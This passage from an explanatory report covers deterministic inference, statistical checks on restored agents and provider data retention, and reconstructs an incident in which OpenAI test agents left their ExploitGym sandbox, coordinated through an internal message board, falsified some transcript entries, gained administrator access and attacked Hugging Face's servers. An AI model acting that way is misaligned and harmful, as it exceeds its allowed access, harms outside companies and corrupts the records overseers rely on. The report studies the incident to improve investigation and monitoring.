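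With the new kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical, but generating them took longer. In a separate test on Qwen3-8B, ordinary software took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers, the first batch-invariant version took 55, and a version with a better attention kernel took 42.

The experiment is convincing evidence about the cause, since changing only the kernels removed all the variation. It is weaker evidence of how much agents vary in practice, because the lab used a short factual question, and a different prompt could have produced two distinct answers or 900.

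### SGLang, LLM-42 and CoRun

Within two weeks, the developers of SGLang, a popular open-source program for serving models, had added the lab's method to it. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that in the hardest of its tests, 50 trials of a prompt produced as many as 18 distinct outputs in normal mode and one in deterministic mode. Deterministic mode took 34% longer than normal mode on average, while the lab's version took 61.5% longer (42 seconds instead of 26).

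SGLang also makes random choices repeatable. It uses a seed to compute a random-looking number for each possible token, adds that number to the token's score, and picks the token with the highest total. The same seed and scores always give the same token, even at temperatures above zero, which deployed agents often use.

Batch-invariant kernels slow down everyone in a batch, even if only one user needs a repeatable answer. Gond and colleagues measured this in SGLang. Eleven ordinary requests ran at 931 tokens per second in total. When one of the eleven needed exact repetition, the whole batch fell to 415. Their own system, LLM-42, reached 911 because it lets the server generate text in the usual fast way and checks only the requests that need it. For each of those requests, LLM-42 works as follows:

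1. It processes the prompt without mixing it with other users' prompts, so the first token is repeatable.
2. It generates a group of further tokens, say 64, with ordinary kernels.
3. It runs the same model over that group again in a batch of fixed size, which fixes the order of addition.
4. It keeps the tokens up to the first mismatch, takes the checker's token at that point and discards the rest.
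5. It replaces the stored intermediate results with the checker's own, so that small errors don't carry forward, and continues.

The user sees only checked tokens. In the worst workload, redoing the discarded tokens added 11% to the number generated.

CoRun takes a third approach, keeping the batch size constant. Zhao and colleagues noticed that most ordinary kernels treat every position in a batch alike, so a request's result depends on the batch's size but not on the request's position in it. CoRun processes each prompt alone, then generates tokens in batches of exactly 256, filling empty positions with dummy tokens. It also ties each request's random numbers to the request, so they don't change if the request moves to another position.

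| | SGLang | LLM-42 | CoRun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models in the speed tests | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen3-235B-A22B, DeepSeek-V3, Hy3 |
| Workloads | 256 requests, with prompts and answers of 1,024 to 8,192 tokens | 4,096 requests from chats, scientific papers or synthetic text | 300 requests from live-service records, code editing or synthetic text |
| Speed | 34% slower on average than ordinary SGLang | With every request checked, faster than SGLang's deterministic mode on seven of eight workloads | 15% to 324% more throughput than the batch-invariant mode of vLLM, another serving program |
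| Works best for | Debugging | Services where few requests need exact repetition | Large test runs that keep the server full |

Each team measured its own system against a rival, and the results don't fully agree. Gond and colleagues found that LLM-42 usually beat batch-invariant kernels even when every request needed checking. Zhao and colleagues found that, when every request needed checking, LLM-42 lost to both batch-invariant kernels and CoRun. Zhao's team used busier servers and mostly larger models, and their figures suggest that LLM-42 has particular trouble with mixture-of-experts models, such as Composer. With one such model, LLM-42 discarded 45% of the tokens it first generated, compared with 24% for an ordinary model of similar size. Zhao and colleagues suspect that a tiny error can send a token through different sub-networks, which changes the calculation.

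CoRun looks like the better fit for September's intrusion tests, in which every request would need the same treatment and hundreds could run at once. However, the evidence that it is exact is thin. Zhao and colleagues compared 32 prompts per model and generated at most eight tokens for each. Eight tokens would have shown no variation in the Thinking Machines experiment, where the answers first diverged at token 103. CoRun also has a mathematical proof, but it assumes that every kernel behaves as the researchers say. A test with thousands of tokens per prompt would take little compute and be much more persuasive.

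### What the guarantees leave out

All three methods stop other users' requests from changing the output. But a server's calculations can also vary when it processes a long prompt in chunks, or reuses stored results from an earlier request that began with the same text. *Vosti* (2026) reports that when researchers varied factors like these, the scores still differed under both vLLM's batch-invariant mode and SGLang's deterministic mode. The researchers describe these differences as limits on what the modes cover, not necessarily as bugs.

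This affects restored agents in particular. On 1 March, the company's server may have held stored results for the agent's first 59 messages and calculated only the 60th. In September, the server has to process all 60 again from the saved text, and it may add numbers in a different order even though the text is identical. LLM-42 avoids the problem by not reusing results between turns, which is slow for agents that send a long history at every step. Testers who want an exact match should check that the March server also reused nothing, or record which parts it reused.

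New hardware is a bigger obstacle. CoRun's guarantee explicitly excludes changes to the GPU architecture, kernel version, number format or number of GPUs sharing the model. *BlockLock* (2026), which describes another system for fixing the layout of a batch, treats each GPU architecture as a separate deployment with its own guarantee. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* reports identical results on repeated runs in experiments that held the GPU model, software, number format and division of work among GPUs constant.

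*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) removes part of this obstacle. Its method sets the order of addition by the size of the calculation alone, so every GPU performs the same steps. The results were identical on three generations of Nvidia GPUs. These results cover the model's linear layers, which do most of the matrix multiplication, but a complete model also needs attention and normalisation to match.

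So for now, a company that wants exact repetition should save a full copy of its serving software along with the weights, and record which GPUs it used. It will probably still be able to rent the same GPU model six months later, but it might not be able to after several years.

The company also has to turn on deterministic mode in advance. If the March server used ordinary kernels, each answer depended on the changing sizes of the batches in which its request was processed, which few companies are likely to record. Running the September server in deterministic mode would give repeatable answers, but they could all differ from the March one. Keeping the mode on is therefore necessary, but expensive. If the company spends $3,000 a month on GPUs, a 34% slowdown adds about $1,000 a month, compared with roughly $25 to store a year of the agent's state. LLM-42 would let the company pay for determinism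 only on a sample of requests, or on those in which the agent uses a risky tool.

### Whether a test needs exact outputs

Gond and colleagues list safety audits among the tasks that need identical outputs, and some audits do need them. If an engineer can exactly reproduce a mistake, such as a payment to the wrong account, she can remove one note from the agent's memory, or one line from its prompt, and see whether the mistake disappears. If the output varied even without an edit, she would need many runs to tell whether the edit had any effect.

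A word-for-word match with a March output would also help confirm that the restore worked, but a mismatch wouldn't prove that it failed, because a new version of the serving software alone may have caused the difference.

Reproducing an output exactly can mislead testers in a capability assessment, however. *Stochastic CHAOS*, a 2026 paper by Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, argues that a single deterministic output hides the range of behaviour that a test should measure. Suppose the March agent, at its normal temperature, has a 10% chance of breaking into a server each time it tries. At a temperature of zero with batch-invariant kernels, it makes the same attempt every time. If that attempt fails, running it 100 times tells the testers no more than running it once. An attacker who let the agent try 50 times at its normal temperature would have a 99.5% chance of at least one success.

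That is a good argument against testing only at zero temperature but a weaker one against deterministic software, because SGLang's seeds allow outputs to be both varied and repeatable. Testers can run the exercise with 1,000 different seeds at the agent's normal temperature to see the full range of behaviour, and later repeat the one attempt that succeeded to study how it worked.

Identical text also matters less when the question is whether the agent succeeded. In *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic* (2026), researchers sent 70 prompts to Gemma 4 31B, five times each, through a busy server. The model had to judge whether documents met a requirement. Its output varied on 58 of the 70 prompts, mostly in the wording of its comments, but its verdict varied on only five. With batch-invariant kernels, nothing varied, and the run took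 66 minutes instead of 56.

Five changed verdicts in 70 is still a lot if someone relies on each one. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of commercially hosted models that found a gap of up to 70% between the best and worst outcomes across repeated runs at supposedly deterministic settings, though that figure compares extremes. There is no obvious reason why rounding errors would favour success over failure, so they should mostly cancel out over hundreds of attempts. Testers can therefore estimate the March agent's ability without exact repetition, provided they run enough trials.

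### How many trials are enough

Before trusting the restored agent, the testers would want to know that it performs like the original. If the company ran a set of harmless reference tasks on 1 March and kept the results, the testers can run the same tasks on the restored agent in September and compare the success rates.

The number of trials depends on the smallest difference they want to detect. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the two success rates and *d* the difference between them. The number of independent trials that each version needs is about

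*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / *d*²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so two identical agents would appear to differ in one comparison out of 20. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the test would detect a real difference of size *d* four times out of five. Near a 50% success rate, the part in square brackets is about 0.5. Detecting a 10-point difference then takes about 7.84 × 0.5 / 0.01, or 390 trials per version. Halving the difference to 5 points quadruples the number to about 1,570.

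Finding no significant difference doesn't show that the agents perform alike, because a test with ten trials per version can easily miss a real difference. To support a claim of equivalence, the testers should choose a margin in advance, such as 10 percentage points, and check that the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within it. If the two agents are identical and succeed about half the time, the testers need about 430 trials per version for an 80% chance of passing this check with a 10-point margin, and about 1,710 with a 5-point margin.

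Those figures assume that every trial has the same chance of success. Real tasks vary in difficulty, which can reduce the number of trials needed when both versions attempt the same tasks equally often. Suppose the agent succeeds 90% of the time on half the tasks and 10% of the time on the other half. Its average is 50%, but each result is fairly predictable, so testers who compare the versions task by task need only about 140 trials per version to detect an overall 10-point difference. This reduction applies only to comparisons on those tasks. Estimating how the agent would do on other intrusion exercises requires testing it on a wide range of exercises, however many times it repeats each one.

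Equal scores on harmless tasks don't prove that the agents would do equally well at breaking into a network. An adapter from the wrong week might handle invoices just as well but refuse fewer dangerous requests. The reference tasks should therefore include some that use the ability being tested, such as finding a flaw in a small practice program.

### Checking which model wrote a log

Many companies won't have run reference tasks in March, but they may have logs of the agent's ordinary work. Testers can use those logs to check whether a saved model produced them, even when the model wouldn't write exactly the same text again.

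The simplest way to compare a model's output with a recording is to give the model the recorded text and check which token it would choose next at each position. Whatever it chooses, the testers feed it the recorded token and move on. This method, called teacher forcing, prevents one early difference from affecting the rest of the comparison. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* uses it to compare calculations across hardware and batch sizes.

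LLM-42's checking step works in almost the same way, so Gond and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how often the right model fails to reproduce its own logs. On chat requests, there were 96 mismatches in about 840,000 tokens, or one in roughly 9,000. On scientific papers, there were 3,351 in about 810,000, or one in roughly 240. The rate evidently depends heavily on the text, so a fixed threshold would be unwise. The testers should first have the restored agent do some similar work, check the new logs against the same model, and use that mismatch rate as the baseline for the March logs.

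The size of each mismatch also matters. Rounding could explain a mismatch if the recorded token was the model's close second choice, but not if the model gave that token almost no chance. Suppose the baseline is ten mismatches in 10,000 tokens, all of them near ties. A candidate model with 12 mismatches, all near ties, could well be the right one. A candidate with 300 mismatches, 100 of them far from a tie, has different weights, or a different prompt or number format.

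For an agent that ran at a temperature above zero, the testers need the seed as well. With SGLang's sampler, they could recompute the random number for each token and check whether the sampler would choose the recorded token. Without the seed, they can only compare how probable the recorded text is under each candidate model. Telling similar models apart this way takes more text, but six months of logs should contain plenty.

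The invented company could use that comparison if it had kept all of its weekly adapters but lost the record of which one was running on 1 March. It could score that day's logs under each adapter. Adapters from neighbouring weeks might be hard to tell apart, because they would give the same answers on nearly all invoices. A match on invoice logs is also weak evidence of how the weights behave on other kinds of text, including requests to attack a network.

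If the company still has the adapter file and saved its hash in March, comparing hashes is quicker than checking outputs and settles the question. Checking outputs is mainly useful when nobody saved a hash, or when an outside provider holds the weights and the customer has to trust the provider about which model is answering. That customer would need the provider to return the scores for each token, or would have to compare answers to many repeated prompts statistically. Either way, it would also need logs from March for comparison.

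## Reconstructing a real incident: OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must attack a program through one particular flaw, and had switched off some safeguards to measure the agents' full ability. Some of the tasks were probably impossible. Agents that got stuck found they could leave messages for one another in Artifactory, an internal service that supplied software packages, and about 1,200 used it as a message board. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran their own code on 41 production servers between 11 and 13 July and downloaded four private code repositories. On 20 July, four days after Hugging Face made the break-in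 public, OpenAI connected it to its agents.

OpenAI then let three outsiders study the records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work on OpenAI's premises, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. They had far more material than most investigators could expect, so the case is a good test of what investigators can learn from extensive records.

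### Billions of tokens to read

OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and its chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. Many were millions of tokens long. OpenAI also gave them about 1.2 million entries from the message board. Most were fragments, because the agents had to cut files into short pieces to post them. The investigators counted more than 70,000 separate messages and files. They identified 5,855 of the files and decoded 4,489.

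Storing this much text is cheap. If the average transcript had 5 million tokens, all 1,300 would total 6.5 billion tokens, or about 26 GB at four bytes per token. At $20 per terabyte, that would cost about 50 cents a month. But one person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need about 37 years to read it all, so the investigators gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, using about $400,000 worth of free access.

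GPT-5.6 Sol was an awkward choice for reading the transcripts because it was also the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. Wijk and colleagues say it made mistakes they didn't notice for some time and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They didn't catch it lying but couldn't rule it out. The transcripts still exist, so someone could check the findings later with a different model.

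### Tracing a hundred messages

The investigators couldn't tell from the transcripts alone which ones were missing, so they estimated how complete the set was by comparing it with the message board, a separate record of the same events. They drew 100 random messages from the board, excluding file fragments, and searched the transcripts for the action that posted each one.

The investigators first tried to trace messages to their authors on their second visit, when they had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Of the 100 messages, 15 concerned the Hugging Face attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages and traced 25% of them. It estimated that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity, and invited the investigators back to see more.

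For the third visit, OpenAI searched for every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the message board's location. The search returned 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. They drew another 100 messages and found the exact action behind 93. For six more, they could identify the agent but not the action, mostly because the agent's transcript had ended too early or had lost that part. They couldn't tell who wrote the remaining message.

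Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their collection produced well over 95% of the board's activity, and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of it. These estimates are reasonable, but 100 messages is a small sample. If 93 of 100 messages are found in the transcripts, the true share could plausibly be between 86% and 97%.

The estimate also covers only what agents posted on that board, so an agent that read the board but never posted would not appear in the sample. OpenAI estimates that the board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages agents sent through Artifactory, but some agents also exchanged files through outside services.

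Other companies could use the same method. The invented company from earlier could pick 100 payments from its February bank statement and look in its agent's log for the tool call behind each one. If it found only 30, it would know that most of the log was missing before drawing conclusions from the rest. The bank statement is useful for this because the agent's logging software didn't produce it.

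### What the records had lost

Some fragments disappeared when an agent's container reset, which returned the agent's memory to an earlier state and removed the latest part of its transcript. Anything the agent had posted on the board stayed there, and one agent later found messages it had written but didn't remember sending. The investigators separately estimate that resets erased about 3% to 4% of what the agents did after finding the board. Any company that restores its agents after a crash could lose records in the same way. It should save the abandoned part of the log under a separate label before restarting the agent.

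Other transcripts stopped too soon. In the sample of 100, some messages appeared between 30 minutes and three and a half hours after the end of the transcript that should have contained them. The investigators don't know how many transcripts OpenAI's systems cut short.

The transcripts also had no times for individual actions, only approximate start and end times for each run. OpenAI said it was not feasible to reconstruct the rest within its limits on time and computing. The investigators therefore found points where an agent had received the current time, for example in a reply from a website, and estimated the times in between. They tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times and predicting each from its neighbours. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the predictions were within five minutes, although the worst was about nine hours off. The known times tended to cluster,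 so errors were probably larger where they were sparse.

An error of a few minutes didn't matter much here, but it could matter a great deal for an agent whose adapter changes every week, because testers might restore the wrong version. Recording the time of each action takes only a few bytes and would have spared the investigators this work.

The outside investigators had even less evidence from before July. OpenAI had switched to a new copy of Artifactory on 6 July after agents caused an outage, and the switch removed all the messages on an earlier board. The investigators saw one transcript from before then. OpenAI reports that it preserved the old system's storage, and its timeline dates the first post there to the minute, on 12 May. So at least some of the earlier evidence still exists, but the investigators didn't get to examine it.

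About 7% of the transcripts also contained entries that the agents had falsified. The investigators found only small tests that were easy to spot, but they acknowledge that more skilful tampering would have been harder to detect. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the investigators' finding, unless the two reports describe different logs.

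The message board's history is uncertain too. By 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the board, agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it. The investigators found no successful deletions but couldn't rule them out. A company that wants to rely on its records should send each entry straight to storage that the agent cannot alter. The same applies to snapshots and memory stores, because an agent that can edit its own saved state can change what a later test measures.

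### The model that investigators could not run

The largest gap was access to the model. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes it as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. On 28 July, the day before the investigation began, OpenAI (2026) announced that it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted it from research access". Wijk and colleagues couldn't prompt the model, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either.

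OpenAI apparently kept the model's weights, the part of the state that matters most for a new capability assessment, but nobody outside the company could use them. It hasn't said that it deleted them. According to its technical report, OpenAI locked down the weights of the model's whole family by 23 July, apart from one checkpoint that it overlooked until 29 July. It stopped all training and inference on the research model on 25 July. It then moved the family's checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys.

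This left the investigators with questions that transcripts can't settle, such as why the agents attacked. OpenAI's report says they were looking for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents had already found a way to produce the right answers, but wrongly believed that the scorer would reject any answer not obtained in the intended way.

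To investigate the agents' motives, Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labeled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts. It labeled the scorer as the main motive for about 60% and solutions or transcripts as the main motive for about 30%. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels carefully, and they say the two motives were often hard to separate. With access to the model, they could have told some restored agents that the scorer checked only the answer, and seen whether those agents still joined.

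The logs can't be used to estimate how often a new group of agents would go on to attack a company. All seven hundred participants were reading the same board, so their decisions weren't independent, and the records in effect describe one run of a large group. The logs do show that agents set up message boards more than once, since they had built one in May and another about five hours before the main board in July.

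The investigators also couldn't measure how much the agents depended on one another. They believe the group reached some goals that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone, but they say it would take further experiments to judge how difficult those goals were. The agents' dependence on one another is central to a capability assessment because a developer needs to know whether one agent is dangerous or only a thousand of them together.

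### A smaller test with the saved records

Testers could answer some of these questions without repeating the attack. They could take 100 transcripts, cut each off just before the agent joined in, and ask the research model for its next action 50 times per transcript, without ever carrying the action out. They could then repeat this with the other agents' invitations removed, for a total of 10,000 requests. Comparing the two sets of answers would show how much the invitations mattered.

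This would measure what the model tends to do at that moment, not whether it could complete an intrusion. To find that out, testers would have to restore an agent and let it act, which requires more than the model's weights.

| Part of the state on 11 July | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Research model's weights | OpenAI encrypted them and moved them to restricted storage |
| Agent's messages and reasoning | In its transcript, apart from any gaps |
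| Message board | OpenAI copied it on 20 July, with a time for each entry |
| Files and programs in the sandbox | Neither report describes a saved copy |
| Artifactory and nearby servers | OpenAI removed Artifactory from the test environment and rebuilt compromised systems |
| Hugging Face's servers | Hugging Face shut the agents out, so testers would need an imitation |

The message board was a shared memory store for 1,200 agents. Early on, the agent that started the board passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a much larger budget, which then sent hundreds of assignments to others. A snapshot of one agent's sandbox would have missed all of this. Testers would have to load the board as it stood when the agent last read it. The entries' timestamps should make this possible if nobody deleted any entries.

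The investigators did have full access to GPT-5.6 Sol, including a version without its cybersecurity filters. They reported using it to read transcripts but did not mention rerunning parts of the incident with it. A rerun would have been worth trying, but its results might not apply to the research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. Both traits probably contributed to the attack.

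### The security case for locking the weights away

OpenAI's report lists the lockdown among its containment steps without justifying it at length, but there are good reasons for it. The research model had just helped defeat a sandbox that OpenAI thought was secure. In late July the company was still rebuilding its systems, and another test in the same environment might have ended the same way. Anyone who stole the weights would have a model that had already helped break into a real company.

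The saved records are also dangerous because they contain working credentials and attack tools, at least until someone revokes the credentials and fixes the flaws the tools exploit. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), another internal model found key material on 19 July that earlier agents had left behind, and used it to create a new administrator credential. Anyone who restores an agent from these records could pass the credentials and tools to the next model.

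Outside testers bring security risks of their own. In August, METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had been probing its public systems and trying to trick its staff into revealing passwords. Around the same time, a bug in METR's website had exposed a database that was supposed to hold only non-sensitive data but included some sensitive information about models. An independent security researcher found and reported the problem.

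This is a strong argument against giving outsiders a copy of the weights, but a weaker one against letting them query the model on OpenAI's premises, where Wijk and colleagues were already reading unredacted transcripts. The smaller test described above would need no internet connection or tools, since the model would only produce text. OpenAI would still have had to decrypt the weights and run them, and it may have had good reasons not to do that in the first few weeks.

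A temporary lockdown therefore seems justified. Reassessment becomes harder the longer the lockdown lasts, because the people who understand the test environment move to other work and the software around the model changes. Removing spare copies and changing keys also creates a small risk of losing the weights permanently, for example if someone misplaces a key, so the company should occasionally check that it can still decrypt the files.

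OpenAI says in its report that it will decide case by case whether to run its restricted models again, with limits on the network and prompts, and with monitoring and review. There is no known public account of anyone running the research model since the lockdown, though OpenAI could have done so without announcing it.

### OpenAI's own findings and the critics

OpenAI could study much more than the outside investigators could. Its staff reviewed millions of runs from training and testing, and they report that the research model probed its surroundings more often over part of its training. They also found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The outside investigation covered only 26 June to 13 July, and its scope did not include checking OpenAI's report.

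Some of OpenAI's findings show that old transcripts can be useful without the model that wrote them. OpenAI's coding product has an "auto-review" mode, in which a second model checks risky actions before they run. The agents in the incident had worked without this mode, but OpenAI ran it over some of their transcripts and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Both results are plausible, but OpenAI improved its monitoring with hindsight. A transcript also can't show whether an agent would have stopped or tried something else after the system blocked it.

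After the incident, OpenAI wrote a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym. The company found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the scaffold and system prompt from OpenAI's products. This is the kind of live experiment that the investigators couldn't do, but the result is hard to interpret because the report doesn't name the model that OpenAI tested. If it was GPT-5.6 Sol, the research model might behave differently. If it was the research model, someone ran it before the lockdown or under an exception that OpenAI hasn't described.

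OpenAI also published too little for anyone else to repeat the tests. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI's report omits the prompt researchers gave the agents and contains no code or real examples of the agents' messages. Hugging Face's account includes code and evidence from its systems.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* also criticises the terms of the outside investigation. The investigators, the commenter objects, had no access to the model behind 95% of the activity and apparently couldn't run ablation experiments, in which researchers remove one factor at a time to see what changes. The commenter also objects to using a model that took part in the attack to analyse it, and compares the exercise to a cover-up. Another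 commenter replies that OpenAI twice let the investigators return for more data.

The objection about access is correct, whatever OpenAI's reasons were. The arrangement also fell short of METR's own standard. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. The suggestion of a cover-up is less convincing, because OpenAI's own check confirmed how incomplete its first set of transcripts was. But OpenAI controlled the scope and could remove any non-public information from the published report.

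### How this differs from a customer's agent

The agents in this incident ran only briefly, many for several days, and none had six months of notes or an adapter that a company retrained every week. Most shared one set of weights. To restore the invented company's March agent, a tester would have to match the right adapter with the right memory store, and this incident doesn't show how well that would work. The closest parallel is the message board, which was only a few days old when the attack began.

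OpenAI owned the model's weights, wrote the test's instructions, operated the sandboxes and collected the transcripts, so it could supply nearly all of the record if it chose to. With a customer's agent, one company may run the model, another may have built the scaffold and a third may store the memory. Each would have only part of the record, so no single search could gather all of it.

OpenAI also had strong reasons to put effort into the reconstruction, because the incident was public and had harmed other companies. Its staff set aside time to answer questions and rebuild datasets. Few companies would do that, or provide $400,000 of analysis, for a smaller incident such as an agent sending a payment to the wrong account.

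Privacy was less of an obstacle than usual. The transcripts came from agents working on test problems, and OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data. By contrast, an agent that has spent six months handling a company's invoices would leave transcripts full of names, prices and bank details. The company might refuse to show these to outsiders, or have a zero data retention contract with the model's provider.

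## What OpenAI, Anthropic and their customers keep

Many companies rent their agent's model from a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic and never hold its weights. They can save their own prompts, code and notes, but a later test also needs the old model. Anthropic has promised to preserve the models it releases, but neither it nor OpenAI has promised to keep its old models running.

### Weights of retired models

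On 4 November 2025, in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every publicly released model, and of models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons include research on past models and the speculative possibility that models have interests of their own. Anthropic calls this a low-cost step, which fits the storage prices for Composer's weights. Serving a model to the public costs much more, and Anthropic says the cost rises roughly in line with the number of models it serves.

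Customers therefore lose access to a model long before anyone loses its weights. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, as of 17 November 2026, the company gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model, and requests to a retired model fail. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4 on 15 June 2026. A company whose agent ran on Opus 4 in March could not have tested that agent in September unless it used the model through Amazon or Google, which set their own retirement dates. Anthropic hopes to make past models publicly available again. It exempted Claude Opus 3 from the usual shutdown but, according to The Decoder, has made no similar commitment for future models.

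The promise doesn't mention intermediate checkpoints, customers' fine-tuned versions or the software that serves a model. It may also exclude experimental models that Anthropic tests but hardly uses. That could be a serious gap, since the Hugging Face attack involved an unreleased OpenAI research model.

Anthropic's promise to keep the weights also lasts only as long as the company does. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, suggests that Anthropic should arrange for someone else to take over the weights if it closes. This would be worth doing. A sale could also put the weights at risk, as the uncertainty over Composer's old versions shows.

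OpenAI's page on retired models, as of 18 November 2026, lists shutdown dates but doesn't say whether the company keeps the weights. OpenAI must keep at least some old weights for a while, because it offers some developers dedicated capacity after a shutdown. It promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, three for specialised variants, and sometimes only two weeks for previews. But the page lists two versions of GPT-4o with a notice date of 14 October 2026 and a shutdown date of 14 January 2027, only three months later, and doesn't explain the shorter notice.

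### Customers' fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a customer's own examples. Customers' software sends requests to the resulting model through OpenAI's API, but customers don't receive the model's weights. As of 6 November 2026, OpenAI keeps the data stored for a fine-tuning job until the customer deletes it.

Suppose the invented company had built its agent on GPT-4o and ordered a fine-tuning job every week instead of training its own adapter. Each job would have produced a separate model, so testers could have called the March version in September 2026. But a fine-tuned model shuts down with its base model, so testers could not call that version after 14 January 2027. OpenAI's policies don't make clear whether OpenAI keeps the fine-tuned weights after that.

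A cloud host may offer more time. Microsoft, which also sells access to OpenAI's models, plans to retire fine-tuned copies of one of those two GPT-4o versions on 31 March 2027. It invites OpenAI's customers to bring over their training data and fine-tune again. That would keep a product running, but with a new model that might not have the same abilities as the March one.

OpenAI is also winding down self-serve fine-tuning. It closed the service to new organisations on 7 May 2026, and from 6 January 2027 it will no longer let existing customers start new jobs.

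### Default periods for prompts and outputs

OpenAI and Anthropic keep most API traffic for a month or less, but some of their agent products keep transcripts for years. By default, OpenAI keeps API prompts and responses for up to 30 days in logs it uses to detect abuse. Its Responses API also stores each response for at least 30 days unless the customer turns storage off. OpenAI keeps the conversations, agents and searchable document collections that customers create on its servers until the customers delete them.

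Anthropic's published rules are harder to reconcile. As of June 2026, *How long do you store my organization's data?* gave a 30-day limit for storing API inputs and outputs. As of 10 November, *API and data retention* states that Anthropic doesn't retain conversation content by default, except for certain models. The later document refers readers elsewhere for standard retention periods, so it may describe only what individual features store. Customers should assume that Anthropic may delete its copy as soon as the response arrives and will normally delete it within 30 days.

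Anthropic keeps transcripts much longer for some of its agent products. It keeps those from Claude Managed Agents, which run on a service it hosts, until the customer deletes them. Organisations can also retrieve transcripts of Claude Code and Cowork sessions on their users' machines through a compliance service, which stores them for six years by default. If the invented company's agent had called the API directly, Anthropic would normally have deleted its copy of the 1 March session by the end of the month, whereas a managed agent's full transcript would probably still exist in September.

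If Anthropic's automated systems flag content as a possible violation of its usage policy, the company can also keep the content for up to two years and the systems' scores for up to seven. This could preserve evidence of an attempted break-in, but the surviving logs would be a biased sample because they would leave out any attempts the systems missed.

### Zero data retention and its exceptions

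Under a zero data retention contract, the provider normally doesn't store the customer's text, but Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers, which check text for signs of misuse, and it can keep flagged content. At both companies, the contract doesn't cover features that need stored data, so a customer can still have files or agent sessions on the provider's servers. The customer can also still save its own copy of every request.

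On 9 June 2026, Anthropic stopped offering the arrangement for its most capable models and began keeping their prompts and outputs for 30 days. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks are visible only across many requests. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping that one will work. Anthropic expected the change to be unpopular, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

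OpenAI announced an alternative on 19 August, in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Its Private Safety Processing runs automated checks across related requests while the text stays on infrastructure the customer controls. OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert. It was also developing an option to store the text, encrypted with a key only the customer holds.

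According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, its 30-day data retention rule was still the default on 24 November. Eligible customers can use zero retention for a limited time with the Fable models, the more widely available of the models it covers. Anthropic intends to move these customers to a system that lets them keep the monitoring data in their own cloud storage. Willing (2026) reported on 2 September that Anthropic was backing away from the rule after objections from business customers, but the article's headline, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, overstated the change.

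Both developers designed these systems to catch misuse, and a 30-day log cannot be used in September to reassess an agent from March. The new arrangements could still help reassessment, because they require customers to set up storage for their prompts and outputs. Once the storage exists, a customer could keep the text for a year at little extra cost. If the customer holds the encryption key, it would have to keep that too, because OpenAI could not decrypt the log without it.

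### Version names and fingerprints

A saved log is much more useful if it identifies the exact model. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, as of 24 November 2026, guarantees that the weights and configuration behind a model's full name never change. Older names include a date, such as claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929, and names since the 4.6 generation do not, but the guarantee covers both. Some older models also have a short alias that points to the latest dated version, so a log that contains only the alias may not identify the weights.

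The same guarantee doesn't cover the software around the model. Anthropic can change its request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic without changing the model's name, and it describes no identifier that would reveal such a change. It tells customers who notice unexpected behaviour that an infrastructure update is the most likely cause.

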